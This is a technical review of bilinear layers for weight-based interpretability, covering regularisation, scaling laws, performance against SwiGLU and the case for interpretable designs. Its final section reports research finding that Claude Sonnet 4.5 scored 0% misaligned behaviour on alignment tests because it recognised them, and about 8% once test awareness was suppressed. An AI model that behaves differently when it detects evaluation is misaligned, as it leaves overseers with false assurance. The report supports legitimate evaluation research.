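A nuclear-norm penalty can remove weak eigenvalues entirely. Suppose the loss for one eigenvalue λ is ½(λ − λ*)², where λ* is the target, and the penalty is 0.1|λ|. The best λ is then 0.1 closer to zero than λ*, or exactly zero if |λ*| is at most 0.1. Targets of 1, 0.3 and 0.05 give eigenvalues of 0.9, 0.2 and 0. A penalty of 0.1λ² would shrink all three by 17% and leave the rank unchanged.

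The same holds for bilinear units with separate rows w and v. Scaling w up and v down by the same factor leaves the product unchanged, so weight decay favours the scaling that minimises |w|² + |v|². The minimum is 2|w||v|, reached when the two rows have equal length. The unit's two eigenvalues are ½(w·v ± |w||v|), and their magnitudes add up to |w||v|, so the minimum penalty is twice the nuclear norm of the unit's matrix. For a whole layer with one output and fixed output weights, the minimum penalty is twice the nuclear norm of Q, and a layer whose units follow the eigendecomposition of Q attains it.

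#### Training the output weight

The effect is stronger if the output weight α is also trained. The unit's size is then t = |α||w||v|, and weight decay penalises α² + |w|² + |v|². The product of these three terms is t², and the average of three positive numbers is at least the cube root of their product, so the penalty is at least 3t^(2/3). The two are equal when α, w and v all have size t^(1/3).

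The table compares the cost of one component of size 4 with that of four components of size 1.

| Penalty | One of size 4 | Four of size 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared size, t² | 16 | 4 |
| Two trained factors, 2t | 8 | 8 |
| Three trained factors, 3t^(2/3) | 7.6 | 12 |

With three factors, concentrating the computation in few units is cheaper even when the total size stays the same.

This also affects whether to read x₁x₂ as a product or as a difference of squares. With fixed output weights, the sum of squared trained weights is 2 for either one product unit or two squared units. When the output weights are trained too, the sum is 3 for the product and about 3.8 for the two squares, so weight decay favours the product.

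In a layer with several outputs, each hidden unit has a column of P, and the length of that column replaces |α|. Weight decay then favours few hidden units, shared by all outputs. This limits the rank of every interaction matrix but does not minimise each rank separately.

The derivation is consistent with the MNIST results, where weight decay reduced the number of important eigenvectors. It does not prove that weight decay causes every low-rank spectrum, since the task itself may need few directions. Language models are also commonly trained with AdamW, an optimiser whose weight decay is not equivalent to adding squared weights to the loss.

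### The order in which features appear

Training can favour low rank even without weight decay, because strong features grow first. In the equations of Sarao Mannelli and colleagues for unlimited Gaussian data, suppose Q already has the same eigenvectors as the target, and leave out the trace term. An eigenvalue q with target λ then changes at the rate

dq/dt = 4q(λ − q)

While a learned eigenvalue q is small, it grows exponentially at a rate proportional to its target λ. Starting from 0.0001, an eigenvalue with target 1 gets halfway there at time 2.3, and one with target 0.1 gets halfway at time 17.3. Each stays near zero for a while and then rises quickly, so stopping early leaves a matrix of lower rank than the target.

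Directions that the target does not use have λ = 0, and the learned network's eigenvalues along them shrink only as 1/(4t). This explains why Sarao Mannelli and colleagues found that the loss falls exponentially if the target uses every direction, but only as 1/t² if the target has fewer units than inputs. Without weight decay, small leftover eigenvalues can therefore persist for a long time.

According to *Neural Quadratic Forms* (2026), individual features can appear suddenly while the loss still follows the smooth scaling laws that researchers observe, falling as a power of data, model size or computation. If feature strengths follow a power law, many small drops in loss at different times add up to a smooth curve.

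#### Width and data

Girardin, Troiani and colleagues (2026), in *How Width and Data Shape Generalization Scaling Laws in Quadratic Neural Networks*, worked out how the error depends on width. In their model, the i-th eigenvalue of the target is proportional to i^(−γ). A narrow network with plenty of data learns roughly the m strongest directions, and its error comes from the rest:

Σᵢ>ₘ i^(−2γ) ∝ m^(1−2γ)

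With γ = 1.25, doubling the width divides the error by about 2.8. If the labels are noisy and data are limited, extra units eventually start to fit the noise. For moderate amounts of data and weak weight decay, the best width grows as (n/d)^(1/(2γ)). With γ = 1.25 and ten times as much data, the best width is about 2.5 times as large and the error is about a quarter of what it was.

Choosing the best width achieves the same rate as tuning weight decay in a sufficiently wide network. Training a wide network and then deleting all but its largest eigenvalues also achieves this rate. Researchers make the same cut when they approximate a layer by its top eigenvectors, so they may sometimes be removing noise instead of useful computation. That could be one reason the SVHN network's loss dipped after heavy truncation, although that network is deeper and its data are not Gaussian.

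*Scaling Laws and Spectra of Shallow Neural Networks* (Defilippis, Xu and colleagues, 2025) had used the same trace penalty to derive scaling laws for networks at least as wide as the input. The results for narrower networks agree closely with simulations but are unproven, because limiting the rank makes the problem non-convex. Girardin and colleagues study networks at the end of training. They credit Ben Arous and colleagues with describing how width affects learning over time, though only for an idealised continuous form of training.

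### Why gated layers train faster

Shazeer had no explanation for why GLUs outperform ordinary MLP layers. In *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers*, Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trace the gain to faster optimisation. They compare the gradients from different training examples. If two gradients point in similar directions, a step that changes the output on one example also changes it on the other, so correcting the two outputs separately is slow.

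In a very wide ReLU network, even two perpendicular inputs of equal length produce gradients with a cosine similarity of about 0.32. Lyu and colleagues show that adding a gate approximately multiplies this similarity by the cosine similarity of the inputs, which is zero for perpendicular inputs. For a bilinear layer, the same calculation gives the square of the inputs' cosine similarity, so inputs with a similarity of 0.1 have gradients with a similarity of 0.01.

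The number of training steps grows with the condition number, the ratio between the largest and smallest eigenvalues of the matrix that compares these gradients. For n Gaussian inputs, the paper's theorem gives condition numbers of order n/d for ReLU and n/d² for its gated version. The second figure can't be right when n is below d², because a condition number is never less than 1. The eigenvalues in the paper's proof give about n and 1 + n/d instead. Either way, gating reduces the condition number by a factor of about d when n is large.

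In experiments on small networks, the ungated network's loss fell sooner, but the gated network later overtook it. Lyu and colleagues also measured lower condition numbers after adding gates to GPT-2 and an image transformer. At equal training loss, they found no clear difference in the gap between training and test loss.

This theory assumes that the weights barely move from their random starting values, so the network learns no new features. It can help explain the speed of training, but not the low-rank structure that trained layers acquire. It also leaves out a limit on what a bilinear layer can fit. The layer computes a quadratic function, which has only d(d + 1)/2 adjustable coefficients, so with more examples than that, some errors will usually remain however long training continues.

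### Separate maps, depth and real data

A bilinear layer with separate matrices W and V can be rewritten as a squared network, because each bilinear unit is a difference of two squares with weights ½(w + v) and ½(w − v). A layer with m units becomes a squared network with 2m units, half of them subtracted. This change of weights is linear and invertible, so it preserves local minima. The theorem of Soltanolkotabi and colleagues therefore covers any bilinear layer with at least d units, as long as it has one output and fixed output weights.

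Training the output weights breaks this guarantee when weight decay is present. If every weight is zero, a small change of size ε alters the output by order ε³ but raises the penalty by order ε². Zero is therefore a local minimum for any data, even when much better solutions exist. Ordinary training starts away from zero and may never reach this point, but no theorem can rule out all bad local minima in this setting.

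When a network has several outputs, matrix recovery becomes tensor recovery. According to Borsoi and colleagues, efficient algorithms with guarantees exist under certain conditions, and the strongest results require nearly perpendicular components. These guarantees are for special-purpose algorithms and do not extend to gradient descent.

Deeper networks are even harder to learn. Livni and colleagues showed in 2014 that a squared network of any fixed depth can be learned in polynomial time by listing every product of inputs and fitting a linear model. But with d inputs and L layers, the number of products grows as d^(2^L). If depth can grow in proportion to log d, no efficient algorithm can learn all such networks, under a standard kind of complexity assumption. This worst-case result leaves open whether gradient descent can learn the functions that occur in practice.

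*An Algorithm for Training Polynomial Networks* (Livni, Shalev-Shwartz and Shamir, 2013) describes an earlier method that builds a deep quadratic network layer by layer. The method guarantees that the training error falls at each step, but not that ordinary training would produce the same network. The SVHN network also shows that low rank may appear only when the layers of a stack are analysed together.

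The landscape theorems of Du and Lee come closest to describing language models, because they allow any data and losses other than squared error. But they assume a single output and one hidden layer that receives fixed inputs. In a transformer, each layer's inputs change as the earlier layers learn, and later layers determine which outputs are useful. The sample thresholds and scaling laws also assume Gaussian inputs, or data that behave like them, so they do not predict how many eigenvectors a feature in a language model should need.

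## What bilinear layers cost in performance

Theory does not predict how much worse a model becomes when its MLP layers are bilinear, so researchers train similar models and compare them. In transformers with fewer than a billion parameters, bilinear layers have done better than ReLU layers and about as well as SwiGLU layers or slightly worse. Making the attention bilinear too worsens performance further. The gaps are small enough that their size, and sometimes which model does better, depends on how researchers set up the comparison.

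### What to hold fixed

Gated and bilinear layers have three weight matrices, while a ReLU layer has two. To keep the number of parameters equal, researchers usually give the three-matrix layers a third fewer hidden units. At a model width of 768, a ReLU layer with 3,072 hidden units and a bilinear layer with 2,048 both have 4.7 million weights. Comparing bilinear layers with SwiGLU layers requires no such adjustment, because they differ only in the activation function σ.

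Two models can also be compared after training on the same number of tokens or for the same length of time. Equal tokens is the better test when text is scarce, and equal time is better when computing power is scarce. But training time depends partly on software and hardware. *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* (2022) reports that SwiGLU at first seemed slower than GELU, so the project chose GELU for its final model. The main cause of the slowdown was SwiGLU's hidden width, which had been reduced to 5,456 to match the parameter counts and did not divide evenly among the GPU's processing units.

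Learning rates, starting weights and other settings in public training code suit the layers that people already use. A new layer that does slightly worse with those settings might catch up if they were tuned for it.

### The 2020 comparison

Shazeer compared the layers in T5, a transformer that learns to fill in missing stretches of text. All versions had the same number of parameters and used the same amount of computation. The first two columns of numbers show the loss on held-out text (lower is better), and the others show scores after fine-tuning on three collections of language tasks (higher is better).

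| Layer | Loss, 65,536 steps | Loss, 524,288 steps | GLUE | SuperGLUE | SQuAD, exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1.997 | 1.677 | 83.80 | 72.76 | 83.18 |
| Swish, no gate | 1.994 | 1.683 | 83.60 | 72.40 | 83.25 |
| GLU with sigmoid | 1.982 | 1.663 | 84.20 | 73.95 | 82.88 |
| Bilinear | 1.960 | 1.648 | 83.79 | 73.81 | 83.82 |
| ReGLU | 1.953 | 1.645 | 84.67 | 73.66 | 83.53 |
| SwiGLU | 1.944 | 1.636 | 84.36 | 74.56 | 83.42 |
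| GEGLU | 1.942 | 1.633 | 84.12 | 73.96 | 83.55 |

ReGLU and GEGLU are gated layers that use ReLU and GELU for σ. After full training, the bilinear layer achieved about 70% of SwiGLU's improvement over ReLU. Swish without a second linear map did not improve on ReLU. In this model, most of SwiGLU's gain therefore came from multiplying the outputs of two linear maps, and the rest came from the nonlinearity in the gate.

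Shazeer trained each version four times for the shorter period, and the standard deviations between runs ranged from 0.003 to 0.010. The bilinear layer's lead over ReLU is much larger than this, and its 0.016 deficit against SwiGLU is probably real too. The 0.003 difference from ReGLU after full training could easily be chance.

The models rank differently across the fine-tuning benchmarks. The bilinear model tied with the ReLU model on GLUE, beat it by a point on SuperGLUE, and had the best exact-match score of any model on SQuAD. Shazeer fine-tuned each model only once, and many of the differences between the gated versions are about as large as the variation between runs.

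The sigmoid GLU did worse than the bilinear layer here, but much better than it in the convolutional networks of Dauphin and colleagues. This may be because those networks had no softmax attention, so without the sigmoid they had little nonlinearity other than the products.

### Equal data and equal time

Pearce and colleagues compared the layers in 6-layer transformers with about 30 million parameters, trained on TinyStories. They measured these losses:

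| Held equal | Bilinear | ReGLU | SwiGLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes over the data | 1.337 | 1.332 | 1.321 |
| Training time | 1.337 | 1.337 | 1.336 |

With equal data, the bilinear model's loss was 0.016 higher than SwiGLU's, or about 1.6% higher perplexity. SwiGLU reached the bilinear model's final loss with 6% fewer passes over the data. With equal training time, the difference almost disappeared. Pearce and colleagues say these results held at all the sizes they tried, but they give figures only for this one.

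Together, the two rows imply that each SwiGLU step took about 6% longer. Arithmetic can explain little of this, because the Swish function adds only a handful of operations to the 1,536 multiplications per token that each hidden unit's weights require in a model of width 512. The delay more likely came from moving intermediate results in and out of the GPU's memory. A fused kernel, which performs several operations in one routine, avoids much of that traffic. Pearce and colleagues note that better kernels might change the result, and the change would probably favour SwiGLU.

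Unfused kernels have slowed other experimental layers more than this. In *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?*, Ge, Yang and Nie (2026) tested a new gate without a fused kernel, and it lowered training speed by 10% and raised peak memory use by 19%. A bilinear layer has an advantage over such gates because it has no activation function to compute. That advantage should be close to zero once both layers have good kernels, so the 6% difference in data is the better estimate of the performance loss.

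### Half a billion parameters

In the largest comparison so far, from January 2026, a researcher trained four language models of about 500 million parameters on FineWeb, one for each combination of SwiGLU or bilinear MLP layers with softmax or bilinear attention. The researcher measured how many batches of text each model needed to reach a loss of 3.0.

Replacing SwiGLU with bilinear MLP layers made almost no difference to performance. Replacing the softmax attention made it slightly worse, and the model with both replacements needed about 4% more training batches than the standard one. That model still normalised the residual stream, queries and keys, so it was not entirely polynomial.

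The 4% figure does not account for differences in model size. The second set of query and key matrices in bilinear attention gave those models about 10% more parameters. If the extra parameters helped, the gap would be larger at equal size. The researcher tried to control for this with differential attention, a published design that also computes two attention patterns. That model did far worse than expected, possibly because of a bug or unsuitable settings, so it provides little evidence about whether the extra parameters helped.

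Softmax attention also ran much faster per step, because it had an optimised GPU kernel and bilinear attention did not. The comparison counted batches and so treated steps as equally fast, on the grounds that someone could write a kernel for bilinear attention too. These runs did not use the shortcut that reduces the compute bilinear attention needs on very long texts.

Earlier runs at about the size of GPT-2 small had gone much worse for the bilinear versions. The researcher suspected that the gap was smaller at 500 million parameters because the training settings, which another project had tuned for a softmax model of the smaller size, no longer favoured the standard model as much. The two sets of runs could also mean that bilinear models improve with scale, but the researcher's explanation is simpler.

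Allowing for all this, the researcher estimated that bilinear attention is between 15% worse and 10% better than softmax attention. The range is a personal judgement, not a statistical interval, and the researcher ran each model only once. This was nearly the simplest version of polynomial attention one could try, so better forms may exist.

### Accuracy on house numbers

The abstract of the χ-net paper by Dooms and colleagues states that these stacks of bilinear layers "retain equal accuracy compared to their baseline counterparts". The paper's own results on the SVHN house numbers show a gap at every depth:

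| Bilinear or ReLU layers | χ-net | ReLU network | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.8% | 85.7% | 1.9 |
| 2 | 84.2% | 86.4% | 2.2 |
| 3 | 85.4% | 87.3% | 1.9 |
| 4 | 86.5% | 88.0% | 1.5 |

The χ-nets made 12–16% more errors than the ReLU networks. They also needed more layers for the same accuracy. The three-layer χ-net did slightly worse than the one-layer ReLU network, and the four-layer χ-net about matched the two-layer one. The appendix more carefully describes the results as near parity.

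χ-nets might compare even less favourably at equal parameter counts. A χ-net layer multiplies the outputs of two linear maps, whereas a plain ReLU layer has only one linear map, so at equal width the χ-net has about twice as many weights in its hidden layers.

Longer training may not close the gap. Dooms and colleagues found that extra passes over the data helped the ReLU networks but sometimes did not help the χ-nets. They point out that a model that learns 6% less from each example can make up for it with plenty of new data, but perhaps not by repeating the same examples.

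These networks used a simple architecture, and the gap may be due as much to the training recipe as to the layers. On ImageNet, polynomial networks with carefully designed normalisation and shortcut connections come much closer to conventional networks. But these polynomial networks also use convolution or attention, so their results do not show that a plain stack of bilinear layers would match a plain ReLU network.

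### What the gate contributes

Most developers of open language models have chosen SwiGLU. *Prox* (2026) calls it the most widely adopted gated layer and lists Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral among the models that use it. But vLLM, a library for running language models, implements a GELU gate for Google's Gemma 3n, and its *nemotron h* page gives squared ReLU as the default for the Nemotron-H models. *CP-MLPs* (Arefin, Heidari and colleagues, 2026) describes bilinear layers as "less common as training blocks in modern LLMs".

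An identity that Arefin and colleagues use explains how the two layers are related:

swish(a) − swish(−a) = a

A bilinear unit computes ab, where a and b are linear functions of the input, and a SwiGLU unit computes swish(a)b. For any a, swish(a) − swish(−a) = a. For example, swish(1) is 0.73 and swish(−1) is −0.27, and the difference is 1. Multiplying both sides of the identity by b gives swish(a)b − swish(−a)b = ab, so two SwiGLU units can reproduce one bilinear unit exactly. A SwiGLU layer with twice as many hidden units can therefore compute anything that a bilinear layer can. The reverse is false, because a bilinear layer computes only quadratic functions.

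Whether a bilinear or SwiGLU layer does better at equal size depends on the task. For the product x₁x₂, a bilinear layer needs one hidden unit. In experiments by Arefin and colleagues, SwiGLU needed two to reach an almost perfect fit, as the identity predicts. A single bilinear layer without biases has no useful terms for the cubic x₁²x₂, while SwiGLU can approximate it. A bilinear language model can build cubic terms in later layers, but this may use up layers that a SwiGLU model can use for something else.

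Arefin and colleagues also compared layers with separate matrices W and V against layers where the two are equal, so that each unit computes a square. If an interaction matrix has p positive and n negative eigenvalues, a layer of squared units needs p + n units for that output, while a bilinear layer needs only the larger of p and n. With ten of each, that is 20 squared units or 10 bilinear ones, but both layers have the same number of input weights because each bilinear unit has two rows of them. If all 20 eigenvalues are positive, the bilinear layer also needs 20 units and uses twice as many input weights. Whether separate matrices are worth the extra input weights per unit depends on how often a task needs positive and negative terms together. These experiments used made-up polynomial tasks, so they do not show how often language modeling needs both.

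#### Changing the gate's shape

Other work from 2026 changed one part of the Swish gate at a time. None of the experiments included a bilinear layer, but some removed features of the gate that a bilinear layer also lacks.

Ge and colleagues replaced the Swish function, which keeps growing for large positive inputs, with MemGLU, a gate that peaks at about 0.9 and then falls back to zero. They trained three pairs of models with 9 million parameters and three pairs with 30 million. MemGLU's loss was 0.11% lower than SwiGLU's at the smaller size and 0.12% higher at the larger size.

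The MemGLU gate is also like the bilinear gate in that negating its input negates its output. Without biases, a layer with either gate gives x and −x the same output. Swish does not have this symmetry. The MemGLU results therefore suggest that the MLP layers of a small language model can treat x and −x alike with very little loss in performance.

*Closed Gates Leak* (2026) made the opposite change, also without detectable harm. It set the gate to exactly zero for negative inputs, where Swish normally lets a little through. In models with 51 million parameters, trained on a billion tokens, the effect on the loss was too small to distinguish from the variation between runs. The experiment did not test the effect of letting all negative inputs through, as a bilinear gate does.

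In both experiments, the models were trained with the altered gate from the start. When Ge and colleagues instead removed the large positive gate values from already trained SwiGLU models, the loss rose by 0.40 at 9 million parameters and by 0.96 at 30 million. Training evidently fits the other weights to the gate the model has. For the same reason, the loss gap that remained after converting TinyLlama to bilinear layers may be larger than it would have been if the model had been trained with them from the start.

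#### Mixing two kinds of layer

In *ParGLU*, Ge (2026) tested whether every hidden unit needs a gate. The experiments used mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many small MLP blocks. Half of each block's parameters went to SwiGLU units and half to squared ReLU units, which have no separate gate. Over three runs per size, this split lowered the average loss by 0.020 at 75 million parameters and by 0.025 at 152 million, but raised it slightly at 30 million.

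In a single run at 75 million parameters, squared ReLU alone also beat SwiGLU alone, by 0.016. This is weak evidence, because SwiGLU's results at that size varied by 0.026 across three runs, and the comparison used SwiGLU's worst run. The reported deficits of bilinear layers against SwiGLU are about 0.01 to 0.02, so a single pair of runs may not be enough to measure them either.

### Above a billion parameters

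No published text language model with more than a billion parameters has used bilinear MLP layers from the start of pretraining. The bilinear version of TinyLlama has 1.1 billion parameters, but it was a SwiGLU model for nearly all of its training. There is also no published scaling law for bilinear models.

The smaller experiments don't show how the gap changes with model size, because the 6% figure at 30 million parameters is for MLP layers alone and the 4% figure at 500 million includes attention. The experiments also used different text, training code and stopping points.

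Results for squared ReLU show why extrapolating to larger runs is risky. *Training nGPT* (2026) compared it with SwiGLU in nGPT, a transformer design that keeps its vectors at a fixed length. SwiGLU's training loss was 0.42% lower with 1 billion parameters, and the difference grew to 1% in larger runs. A squared ReLU unit is a bilinear unit with two equal rows that outputs zero for negative inputs, so this comparison is not a substitute for testing bilinear layers.

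The same loss gap can also take much more training to close at large scale, because the loss falls more slowly late in a long training run. In the 30-million-parameter comparison, a gap of 1.2% was equivalent to 6% of the training data. *Training nGPT* estimates that a gap of 1% is equivalent to 20–25% of pretraining, though SwiGLU's slower steps offset up to 5%. If the bilinear layer's deficit of about 0.7% of the loss in Shazeer's experiment stayed the same in such a run, closing it would take roughly 15% more training.

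## Whether to build models for weight-based interpretability

The argument for building models out of bilinear layers has four premises:

- The weights of such a model give exact access to what it computes.
- Exact access leads to understanding.
- The cost in performance is small.
- Somebody will train these models and use them.

Of the four claims, the one about understanding has the least evidence. Without it, the other three give little reason to change how people build models.

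### What exact access covers

The claim about access follows from the algebra for a bilinear layer or a stack of them. The algebra doesn't fully cover most whole language models built from these layers, because they keep a softmax or some normalisation, neither of which is a polynomial. Some supporters therefore treat exactness as a matter of degree and accept models whose computation is mostly polynomial.

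Mixture-of-experts models are not fully polynomial, because choosing which expert processes a token is not a polynomial operation. The rest of the model can be polynomial once those choices are fixed. If a model picks one of eight experts in each of 20 layers, a token can take 8²⁰ routes, or about 10¹⁸, each with its own polynomial. That is far fewer than the on-off patterns of a single large ReLU layer, but still too many to study one by one. An analyst would instead have to explain each expert separately and then how they combine.

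### From exact access to understanding

Philosophers distinguish knowing why something happened from understanding it. A child who hears that faulty wiring burned down the house knows why it burned, but someone who understands the fire can also explain how faulty wiring starts one and what would have prevented it. Similarly, a person with a complete list of a network's coefficients can calculate any output and still not understand the network's behavior.

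Gauderis and colleagues formally describe what is missing. They represent a model as a diagram of its parts and their connections, together with the function that each part computes. An explanation gives each part a description that people can understand. An analyst can derive this description from the part's place in the diagram or from the function it computes, and the two results must agree. Otherwise an analyst could label a part without checking that the label fits, or describe a network's behaviour without explaining how the network produces it.

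Agreement alone is too easy to achieve, since "a mathematical function" correctly describes every part. Gauderis and colleagues therefore also require an explanation to be faithful, meaning that one could rebuild each part's function from its description to within a chosen tolerance. They prefer the shortest explanation that meets both requirements.

A bilinear layer illustrates both requirements. With 512 inputs, the interaction matrix for one output is perfectly faithful but has 131,328 distinct entries. Two eigenvectors and their eigenvalues take only 1,026 numbers, so they are a better explanation if they reproduce the output closely enough.

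#### What makes an explanation short

In this account, the length of an explanation has two components. The first is the length of a description of the model's parts and their connections, which a computer can measure. The second is the length needed to relate those parts to human concepts, which depends on the person. Rewriting a model improves the explanation only if it saves at least as much on the first as it adds to the second. For example, a rewrite that shortens the description by 1,000 bits is worthwhile if the new parts take 200 more bits to relate to human concepts, but not if they take 1,500 more.

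This helps with the earlier puzzle of Q = aaᵀ + bbᵀ, where the eigenvectors mix the two features. Writing down the eigenvectors takes about as many numbers as writing down a and b. So a and b are preferable only if they are easier to explain, which we can't determine from Q alone.

Gauderis and colleagues prove that compression always improves the explanation if the code used to measure length ranks models in the same order as people would rank them by ease of interpretation. The proof does not supply such a code, and finding one is the hard part. They suggest favouring sparse, low-dimensional or hierarchical models, because they conjecture that people can understand most of the important behaviour of a system that has learned explanatory knowledge. The conjecture may be false for some networks, and they expect the search for a shorter description to fail for those networks too.

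Gauderis and colleagues also say that faithful explanations of the parts combine into a faithful explanation of the whole. This is true if each part's explanation is exact. If the explanations are only accurate to within a tolerance, small errors in the early layers of a deep bilinear stack can grow large by the end, so the error of the whole network also needs a limit. They impose this limit when they rewrite a model, but not when they define a faithful explanation.

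#### How a model chooses between "is" and "was"

In an unpublished project in late 2022, Redwood Research tested whether people could get from a model's exact terms to an understanding of it. In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, Shlegeris and Greenblatt recall that Greenblatt wanted to know how language models with two to four layers predict whether the next word is "is" or "was". He picked this question because the prediction accounts for a relatively large part of a small model's loss, whereas researchers often pick behaviour that looks easy to explain.

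The method rewrites the model as a sum of terms. First-order terms give the effect of each word on its own, second-order terms give the effect of pairs, and so on. This worked better on polynomial language models than on the standard architecture of the time, so the project is evidence about both kinds of model.

The number of terms was one obstacle. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, a full table has 50,000 entries at first order, 2.5 billion at second order and about 3 × 10²³ at fifth order, even ignoring word positions. One can calculate with such a table without writing it out, but the team found it difficult to make the calculations efficient enough.

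The terms Greenblatt could inspect were also hard to understand. The models added up contributions from single words, subtracted a second-order correction and made third-order adjustments. They also had many small heuristics, one of which gave capitalised words more attention. Greenblatt read a great deal of web text and made some progress, but had no clear way to write the mechanism down. The only obvious way to reproduce the model's statistics was to train another model.

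Shlegeris suspects that networks may have no level of description between their basic equations and their behaviour that preserves most of the information. Biologists can talk about proteins because the parts of one protein interact far more with each other than with anything else. Shlegeris doubts that a network's activations clump together in this way.

The project does not settle the question. It looked for effects of words and combinations of words, before researchers had developed SAEs for language models and global decompositions for bilinear stacks. Because Redwood never published the work, nobody else can check how much a better method would have explained. But the project set a reasonable standard of choosing a behaviour for its importance to the model and then reporting how much of it the explanation covers. Work on bilinear language models has not met this standard yet, and its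 best-known example, the negation circuit, was hand-picked.

Newer methods have not made bilinear transformers easy to interpret. In September 2026, a researcher who trains these models reported great difficulty reverse-engineering a language task and some toy algorithmic tasks. The researcher could not interpret a bilinear transformer the size of GPT-2 small, so could not yet present bilinear transformers as a safe alternative to ordinary ones.

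The same researcher argues that because bilinear models are the easier case, anyone who cannot explain one must be confused about something fundamental. The researcher adds that it is better to be confused about an object that is easy to analyse. If Shlegeris's doubt is justified, people may also fail because some of these models have no short explanation.

### The price of understanding

Bilinear layers can be analysed exactly from their weights, and in models with up to about half a billion parameters, bilinear versions need only a few per cent more training than standard ones. Making the weights understandable may take more than this extra training, because bilinear weights are not automatically easy to read, and even the MNIST classifiers needed regularisation. Training a language model to have sparse or low-rank interactions would probably reduce its performance further, and the published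 comparisons do not include this effect.

How much performance is worth giving up for interpretability depends on the use. One supporter doubts that any company would deploy bilinear models at the frontier if they scaled 50% worse than standard ones. The operator of a power grid might give up more performance for a controller that engineers could fully explain.

### Who would use these models

#### Frontier developers

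Frontier developers would not have to change much to use bilinear layers. DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 all have SwiGLU layers, which become bilinear when one removes a single function. If large models still need only a few per cent more training to compensate, a company could get exact access to its MLP layers with little extra training. If an accident or a near miss made companies look for safer designs, it would help to have one that researchers had already tested.

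At present, however, the company would be paying for access that nobody knows how to use, even on models thousands of times smaller. The weights also describe only one pass through the model. A model that writes 10,000 tokens runs 10,000 times and usually picks each token partly at random, so the whole process does not compute a polynomial even if each run does. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from December 2025, lists sampling, long interactions and tool use among the reasons complete reverse-engineering still seems far off.

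Justifying the switch would therefore require scaling laws for bilinear models and a convincing explanation of a bilinear model large enough to be useful, neither of which exists yet.

#### Small models for high-stakes tasks

A second proposal is to build small networks that each do one thing reliably. A model that often fails can still be useful for finding mathematical proofs, because a computer can check them, but a self-driving car has to be right the first time. Companies might pay well for reliable models in transport, banking or energy, and supporters hope this would draw some investment away from less reliable general systems. During an international pause on advanced AI, countries could also share such models without revealing how to build frontier systems. In biology, a readable model of gene regulation might itself be a scientific result and help target medicines better.

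Slightly worse performance matters less here, but the explanation has to be much more complete. A model's weights can be complicated even when its task is narrow, such as choosing between "is" and "was". Polynomials can also grow quickly outside the range of the training data, which is a disadvantage when unusual inputs are the main danger.

Decision trees and linear models are also alternatives to bilinear networks, and people can already interpret them completely. A bilinear network is worth building only where these simpler models fail. They fail on the SVHN house numbers, for example, but the explanation of the bilinear network trained on that dataset rests mainly on visual evidence.

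The most relevant success so far is the MNIST classifier whose eigenvectors revealed a weakness at the image border. To justify high-stakes use, someone would need to find such weaknesses from the weights in a task where failures cause serious harm, and show that few remain.

#### Test beds for interpretability methods

Researchers can also use bilinear models to develop and check interpretability methods, without deploying the models. This proposal needs the least evidence, since the models can be small and nobody depends on their performance.

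One advantage of building bilinear models is that they can be compared using tensor similarity, which measures how similar two functions are from their weights. According to *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, current architectures do not appear to allow a measure with the same properties. With bilinear models, a researcher could replace part of a network with a simpler polynomial and calculate how far the two functions differ, even on inputs that no dataset contains. The researcher could then detect a substitute that matches the original only on familiar text.

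Bilinear MLP layers are also more similar than GPT-2's to the MLP layers in current models. Each hidden unit multiplies its output vector by its activation and adds the result to the residual stream. In GPT-2, the activation is positive or close to zero, whereas in a bilinear layer it is (w·x)(v·x), which can be strongly positive or strongly negative. One bilinear unit can therefore represent two mutually exclusive things as opposite directions. SwiGLU units can do this too, because their linear factor can have either sign. Results from GPT-2, such as the removal of its normalisation, may therefore carry over less well to SwiGLU models than results from bilinear models.

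The case is weaker for attention, because bilinear attention patterns are denser than softmax ones and findings about one may not apply to the other. This difference also limits the argument that a method which fails on bilinear models has little chance on ordinary ones. The argument is persuasive for methods that work from the weights, but a method that relies on sparse attention patterns might do better on an ordinary transformer.

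Researchers could use a test bed in the way an older proposal for interpretable architectures suggests. They would start with a model small enough to understand, enlarge it slightly, and predict what the larger version will learn before training it. If the prediction was wrong, they would revise the theory before enlarging the model again. A record of such predictions would be better evidence of understanding than a collection of circuits explained only after training.

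### Other architectures designed for interpretability

Bilinear layers are one of several changes researchers have made to transformers to make them easier to interpret. In 2022, Anthropic's softmax linear units multiplied each neuron's input by a softmax over the whole layer, so strongly active neurons suppressed the others. This gave more neurons a recognisable meaning. But the design needed an extra normalisation layer to maintain performance, and that layer may have let the suppressed features through at a smaller scale.

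OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers, from November 2025, keep nearly all weights at zero during training. Each neuron then has only a few connections, so researchers could trace small circuits for simple tasks. But these models need far more computation than ordinary models of the same ability.

In Gauderis and colleagues' terms, sparse weights shorten the diagram because there are fewer connections to describe. Bilinear layers give the connections an exact formula but do not limit their number. A model could use both. If the rows w and v of a bilinear unit each had ten nonzero weights, the unit would contribute at most 200 nonzero entries to an interaction matrix that has 262,144 entries for 512 inputs. Such a model would presumably have many of the drawbacks of sparse training.

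Barbiero and colleagues proposed a stricter approach in 2026. They define interpretability by four symmetries, which can guide the design of a model. Gauderis and colleagues object that these conditions are hard to apply to networks that weren't designed to satisfy them. They prefer a scale on which any model can be more or less interpretable.

Google DeepMind acknowledges some progress on inherently interpretable models but sees no sign that the techniques will become efficient enough for frontier models. This objection is stronger against sparse models than against bilinear ones, whose measured loss of efficiency is small. The problem with bilinear models is that, although their weights can be analyzed with exact algebra, this has so far produced only a few explanations.

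### Tools for the models already in use

The largest interpretability teams have meanwhile moved in another direction. In December 2025, Google DeepMind announced that its team had turned from complete reverse-engineering to what it calls pragmatic interpretability. The team now starts from a safety problem, finds a measurable task that can stand in for it, and tries the simplest methods first.

Its main example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. On Anthropic's existing alignment tests, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0% because it had become better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction for test awareness from its activations, the rate rose to about 8%. Directions from SAEs did no better than the best direction, which came from a single pair of contrasting prompts. The researchers repaired an important evaluation this way while knowing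 very little about how the model recognised tests.

Google DeepMind draws a similar lesson from its own work on SAEs. The team spent much of 2024 improving measures such as reconstruction error, but could not tell from these whether SAEs were useful. They learned more by testing SAEs on tasks. For example, they expected detectors based on SAE features to be more reliable on unfamiliar data, but found that they mostly were not.

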